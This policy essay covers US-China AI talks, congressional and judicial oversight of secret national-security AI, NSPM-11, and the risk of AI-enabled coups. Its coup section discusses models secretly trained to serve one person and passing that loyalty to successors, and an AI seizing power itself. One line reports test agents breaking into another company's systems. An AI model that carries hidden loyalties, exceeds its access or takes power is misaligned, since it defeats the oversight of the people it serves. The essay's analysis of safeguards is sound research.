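The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed. Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Bessent as saying one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". This is a promising subject for rivals, since neither gains if criminals can use such models.

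China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI session during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington the next day. China says the outcomes include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The White House named the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. But in its announcement, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

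The US-China AI incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the NSA. A prompt explanation would help only if they believed it. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. American reporting standards were still unfinished in November.

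Chinese institutions have generally welcomed the AI talks with the United States. The Foreign Ministry called them an "important pathway" for AI governance and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere. Separating the two issues has been difficult because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks.

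On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own. This looks like a security dilemma. The United States restricts chips to protect its lead, and China responds by trying to do without American ones, which would leave Washington with less influence later.

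Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Nor has either government defined the "major" military actions that Bessent said AI must not take by itself. The agreement might also allow a commander to approve a machine's recommendation after only two seconds.

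Trump has also given conflicting signals. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. In November he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" and would work on them together, but he also opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

The US-China AI talks may also be useful to intelligence agencies. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks offer insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China can learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but say little. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two countries would share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation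 and competition* (2026). Testing methods are a sensible place to start because a government can explain how it tests for a danger without revealing how capable its best model is.

The governments scheduled their next session on AI for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, but no public account seems to have appeared by early December. Contacts between the two armed forces were easier to confirm. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce the risk of unsafe military encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A written agreement on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed with one another about it.

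## Civilian control, secrecy and the concentration of power

An AI system that gives a state an advantage over its rivals can also give it more power over its own citizens. Democracies limit that power through civilian control, which means that armed forces and intelligence agencies answer to elected and legally accountable civilians. The Chinese Communist Party firmly controls its army, but this is not civilian control in the democratic sense, because no independent court or free election holds the party to account. Even an elected leader can misuse an obedient army or spy service, so people outside the chain of command need to be able to see what these institutions do.

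### What overseers need to know

| Check | Power | Information it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative committees | Question officials and change the law | Which programmes exist and what they do |
| Budget votes | Cut off money | What each programme costs, including secret ones |
| Inspectors general | Investigate an agency from inside | Complete records and honest complaints from staff |
| Courts | Approve surveillance and stop unlawful acts | An accurate account from the government, or a victim who knows enough to sue |
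| Whistleblowers | Alert any of the others | First-hand knowledge and a safe way to report it |

Overseers get most of their information from the agencies themselves. They also need protection from the leaders they watch. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had acted unlawfully but did not reinstate them. In Britain, a minister and a senior judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' work, but the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports.

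### The Church Committee

Until the mid-1970s a few senior members of Congress oversaw American intelligence, and many of them preferred not to ask questions. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate responded the next month by setting up an investigation under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) examined how the government could protect people's security without destroying their liberties.

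The Church Committee found that telegraph companies had been giving the NSA copies of international telegrams under an arrangement called SHAMROCK, which began in 1945. The CIA had intercepted mail to the Soviet Union and China and had targeted civil rights leaders such as Martin Luther King, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The FBI had infiltrated and disrupted political groups in a campaign called COINTELPRO. *Curtailment of the National Security State* (Lacy, 2019) describes wiretaps and break-ins against people who had merely fallen out of favour with an official.

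These programmes lasted so long because the institutions that could have checked them lacked information. Congress didn't know what to ask about. Courts had no cases to hear, because people can't sue if they don't know someone is reading their mail. Many employees of the agencies and telegraph companies knew, but hardly any told outsiders.

The committee published 2,702 pages of findings, although President Ford wanted it to release only a summary. He banned political assassinations by executive order, and the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, as the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* recounts. The House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress set up the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve spying on suspected foreign agents in the United States.

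The new overseers knew more than their predecessors, but that did not always help the public. The court and the committees knew that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but citizens learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the evidence. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme.

### The double black box

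Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI will make this kind of oversight harder. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she calls secret national security decisions a black box, because outsiders can't see how officials make them. AI models are often black boxes too, because even their developers can't fully explain an answer. When an agency uses such a model in secret, outsiders can't see what the officials are doing, and the officials can't see how the model reached its advice. Deeks is concerned that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, even when officials mean well.

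Agency lawyers are often the only people who review a secret operation before it starts. *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book published by the Miller Center, explains that these lawyers may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, or whether it was obtained illegally. Engineers gain influence and lawyers lose it, because engineers decide which outcomes a system should favour. Courts depend on what the lawyers tell them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once gave the surveillance court a false description of the NSA's surveillance tools because it misunderstood how they worked, even though they were simpler than a neural network.

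Congress may not learn that AI wrote an important intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail, so it may not know which incidents to investigate. After a drone strike kills civilians, observers often can't tell whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried it out. With AI, the blame might also lie with the developer, the contractor who adapted the model or the operator who trusted it. Freedom of information law does not apply to contractors.

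Deeks also expects leaks and rivalry between agencies to become weaker checks. This is likely because fewer people are involved when software does the work. Those who remain may have more to fear from talking to the press. In July 2026, federal prosecutors in New York subpoenaed several New York Times reporters in a leak investigation.

However, AI could make some oversight easier. An analyst's reasons for choosing a target may exist only in the analyst's memory, but a computer system can record every question staff put to a model and every file the model opened. These records would help overseers find out who asked for what, though they would not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

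Deeks's main remedy is a law for high-risk AI modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. She also proposes a joint committee of Congress on AI with permanent expert staff, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, an interagency review process, and an independent board of experts. Allies, state governments and technology companies could also check the federal government, because it needs their help.

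Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, agrees with the diagnosis but doubts some of the remedies. Officials can report covert operations one at a time, while a battlefield AI system may run day and night and produce countless recommendations. She also thought AI companies, which were eager for military business, were unlikely to restrain the government. Anthropic did try in 2026, but the Pentagon's response gives other developers good reason not to do the same.

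### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

Deeks observed that, so far, only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own use of national security AI. The Biden administration's rules were the most detailed. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) told agencies to adopt AI while protecting human rights, civil liberties and privacy. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the specific rules.

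The framework banned nine uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, and making the final decision on an asylum claim. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They also could not remove human control from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

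Other uses counted as "high-impact", such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Agencies could proceed with these only after further precautions.

| | Framework of October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine specific uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Steps before use | Written risk assessment, realistic tests and trained operators for high-impact uses | General duty to test; details left to later policies |
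| Records | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the White House; public count of waivers | Left to a later policy |
| Who answers for misuse | Named officials within each agency | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. Under the new memorandum's accountability clause, 2(d), commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that the use of AI respects the Constitution and Americans' privacy. The administration presents this as a simpler route to the same goal. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) claims that NSPM-11 keeps clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. In NSPM-11 itself, the administration blames its predecessors for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption.

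Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, partly agrees. Experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, and he thinks the clause would be a meaningful step if the administration took it seriously. But he adds that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks (Nguyen and Horowitz).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that NSPM-11 contains no practical instructions to replace the framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also raises concerns about the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional rights also protect noncitizens in the United States. The phrase can't take those rights away, and clause 2(d) separately requires respect for the Constitution.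 Still, an analyst deciding whose records to search could easily read the phrase as permission to take less care with foreigners' data.

The 2024 framework was weaker than its list of bans suggests. Some bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and an agency could avoid others by not relying "solely" on AI. Officials could waive safeguards for a year at a time, the list of high-impact uses was not public, and the next president cancelled the whole framework with a signature. But it set out in advance what operators must not do, and it created records that an inspector general could check. NSPM-11 identifies who is to blame after an abuse, but without similar records, investigators may never discover that the abuse took place.

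The ban on "unlawful" surveillance also covers only what the law prohibits. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it obtains a person's phone location data. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, Jay Clayton accepted that the ruling applies to intelligence agencies. Asked whether it limits their access to data that anyone can buy, he said only that he would review the matter if confirmed, and clause 2(d) doesn't settle the question either.

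Clause 3(c) required a more detailed policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, with rules on implementation and reporting. These systems are the classified and military networks that ordinary federal technology rules mostly leave out. The new policy should match the civilian government's AI rules as closely as is appropriate. Those rules require tests and impact assessments for high-impact uses, so a policy that follows them closely could restore much of what agencies lost with the framework. No text appears to be public as of early December, and a classified annex due on the same day as the policy would stay secret anyway. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* is a separate document that covers the cybersecurity of these systems and the committee that must help write the AI policy.

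### The intelligence bill for 2027

Congress could make some duties harder to cancel. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate on 20 May, and it was still a bill when senators questioned Clayton in July. The May text would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell the intelligence committees every 180 days about any novel use of AI that an agency is considering for the coming year.

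This partly answers Patel's objection, because agencies would report novel uses rather than every output. A use would count as novel if it was missing from the agency's inventory, broke a restriction recorded there or was "high-impact". But the bill leaves the definition of "high-impact" to executive policy, so an administration could report less by narrowing the term. The reports would also be classified.

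For intelligence that might inform lethal strikes, agencies would have to label any AI output with the model's name, the task it did and a contact person. The director would also review how the agencies use AI to choose targets, including whether a human must check its output before anyone else receives it.

The rules on AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, are more cautious. The director would have a year to review whether the agencies could trace everything an agent does to a cleared person on whose behalf it acts. Until then, other departments could not use agents on intelligence agencies' information. The director would then have to issue guidance and consider requiring logs and ways to reverse unauthorised actions. A duty only to consider logs is weak, since logs would make agents' actions traceable.

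The bill would also help whistleblowers. At present, an intelligence employee who wants to take an urgent complaint directly to the committees must first get instructions from the director on how to do so securely, and the director can delay giving them. Under the bill, the employee could go ahead if no instructions came within seven days. However, the bill's AI provisions cover only the intelligence agencies and include no list of banned uses comparable to the 2024 one.

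### Could AI make a coup easier?

Most of these rules assume a government that wants to stay within the law, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely to try. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Among these fields, public tests in 2026 came closest to showing such ability in hacking.

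**AI could replace the people a coup needs.** Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag lawmakers out, but they did not do it. The lawmakers voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. If the troops had been obedient machines, the vote might never have happened.

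A robot army would take years to build, and few armed forces could hide it. Surveillance and prosecution are mostly office work, which AI can take over sooner. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines records like tax filings, camera footage and purchased data to find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A leader could use it against political opponents and spare allies, and the victims would find it very hard to prove selective prosecution. Such prosecutions could be part of a slower route to power, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Davidson described this route in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*.

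O'Keefe argues that human staff restrain a president because they have consciences and fear prosecution. SHAMROCK suggests that this restraint is weak when the abuse is secret and each person's part in it is small. It seems stronger when soldiers face a crowd or a parliament.

**An insider could train an AI model to secretly serve one person.** Current tests can't rule out this kind of hidden tampering. It would be harder than planting a flaw in one company's code, because the model would have to recognise the right moment to act in circumstances the insider could not foresee, and stay loyal through later training. Nobody appears to have found a hidden loyalty of this kind in a deployed model. The danger would grow if AI systems trained their own successors, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on.

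**A few people could have the best AI to themselves.** In 2026 no developer kept a clear lead in AI hacking ability for long. A lead could last much longer if AI sped up its own development or if a single state project replaced the competing companies. The risk of exclusive access is therefore a stronger argument against a state monopoly than against the present market.

Military law, courts and rival agencies are the safeguards usually cited against a concentration of power, but each has limits. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but military law binds people, so it protects the public only while people hold the important posts. Judges have no troops and depend on officials to carry out their rulings. Rival agencies could resist if each controlled its own AI, but probably not if they all ran the same model under instructions from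 the same office.

A commenter on a summary of the paper *AI-enabled coups* objected that a plotter who replaced people with AI would have to trust it completely and could no longer use people to control it, so the AI might take power for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might try anyway, and the public would lose its freedom whether the plotter or the AI ended up in charge.

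### What protections would stop

Giving legislatures access to information would make it harder to hide an entire programme. O'Keefe wants to go further and require the executive to get Congress's approval before using AI for criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions or military deployments at home. The government could test systems freely, but officials who put one into use without approval would face penalties. Congress would hire its own experts, with separate staff for each party, so that it need not rely on the executive's assessments.

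One objection to O'Keefe's plan is that a divided Congress might block useful tools or approve dangerous ones along party lines. O'Keefe acknowledges this risk but thinks the alternative is worse. The plan would be most effective against an open expansion of surveillance, because the president would need Congress to approve it in advance, but it would do little if the president's party controlled Congress and wanted the same thing.

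Tamper-evident logs of how an agency uses an AI model would help investigators after an abuse. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If the agency changed entry 500, that entry's fingerprint would no longer match the copy in entry 501. The agency could recalculate every later fingerprint too, so an outside body must regularly receive and keep the latest one. The log could expose an official who deleted evidence of a search through an opponent's records, but it would not reveal a search made on a separate copy of the model that kept no log.

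Rules against control by one person would require a second approval before anyone changed a military model's instructions or used it without monitoring. If two officials each have a 10% chance of going along with an abuse, and they decide independently, both will do so 1% of the time. The second approval adds much less protection if one leader appoints both officials and can replace whoever refuses, so these rules would stop a rogue officer or engineer more reliably than they would stop a president. This is why British warrants also need a judge's approval.

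Models that refuse unlawful orders could replace some of the resistance that human staff now provide. O'Keefe has argued for such models but admits that the law will always have gaps, which a clever model could exploit without breaking any rule. Someone must also decide what the law means. If the model accepts the executive's interpretation, it will refuse little that the president wants. If the developer decides, a company gains a veto over the government, which would also conflict with NSPM-11's rule against suppliers who can disable a system.

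Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by writing a short list of acts that AI systems must refuse to carry out. The list could cover acts that no lawful order would require, such as using force to stop Congress from meeting. But whoever held a system's weights could train the refusals away, and an enemy might trick a weapon into refusing a lawful order. The list would be most useful in systems for domestic surveillance and policing, where a mistaken refusal usually causes delay rather than deaths.

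Independent auditors with security clearances could check whether a model's logs are complete, whether its refusals still work and who changed it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend auditing for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't control them all. Auditors can't yet prove that a model has no secret loyalties, but they can compare its training records with the version in use and question anyone who made an unexplained change.

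Patel and Deeks suggest the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model. It sits within the executive branch but is meant to be independent, its members can see classified information, and it has reviewed facial recognition at airports. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. An audit body for military and intelligence AI would need members the president could not dismiss at will, and the courts may not allow that within the executive branch. Congress could instead place the auditors under its own control, as it did with the Government Accountability Office.
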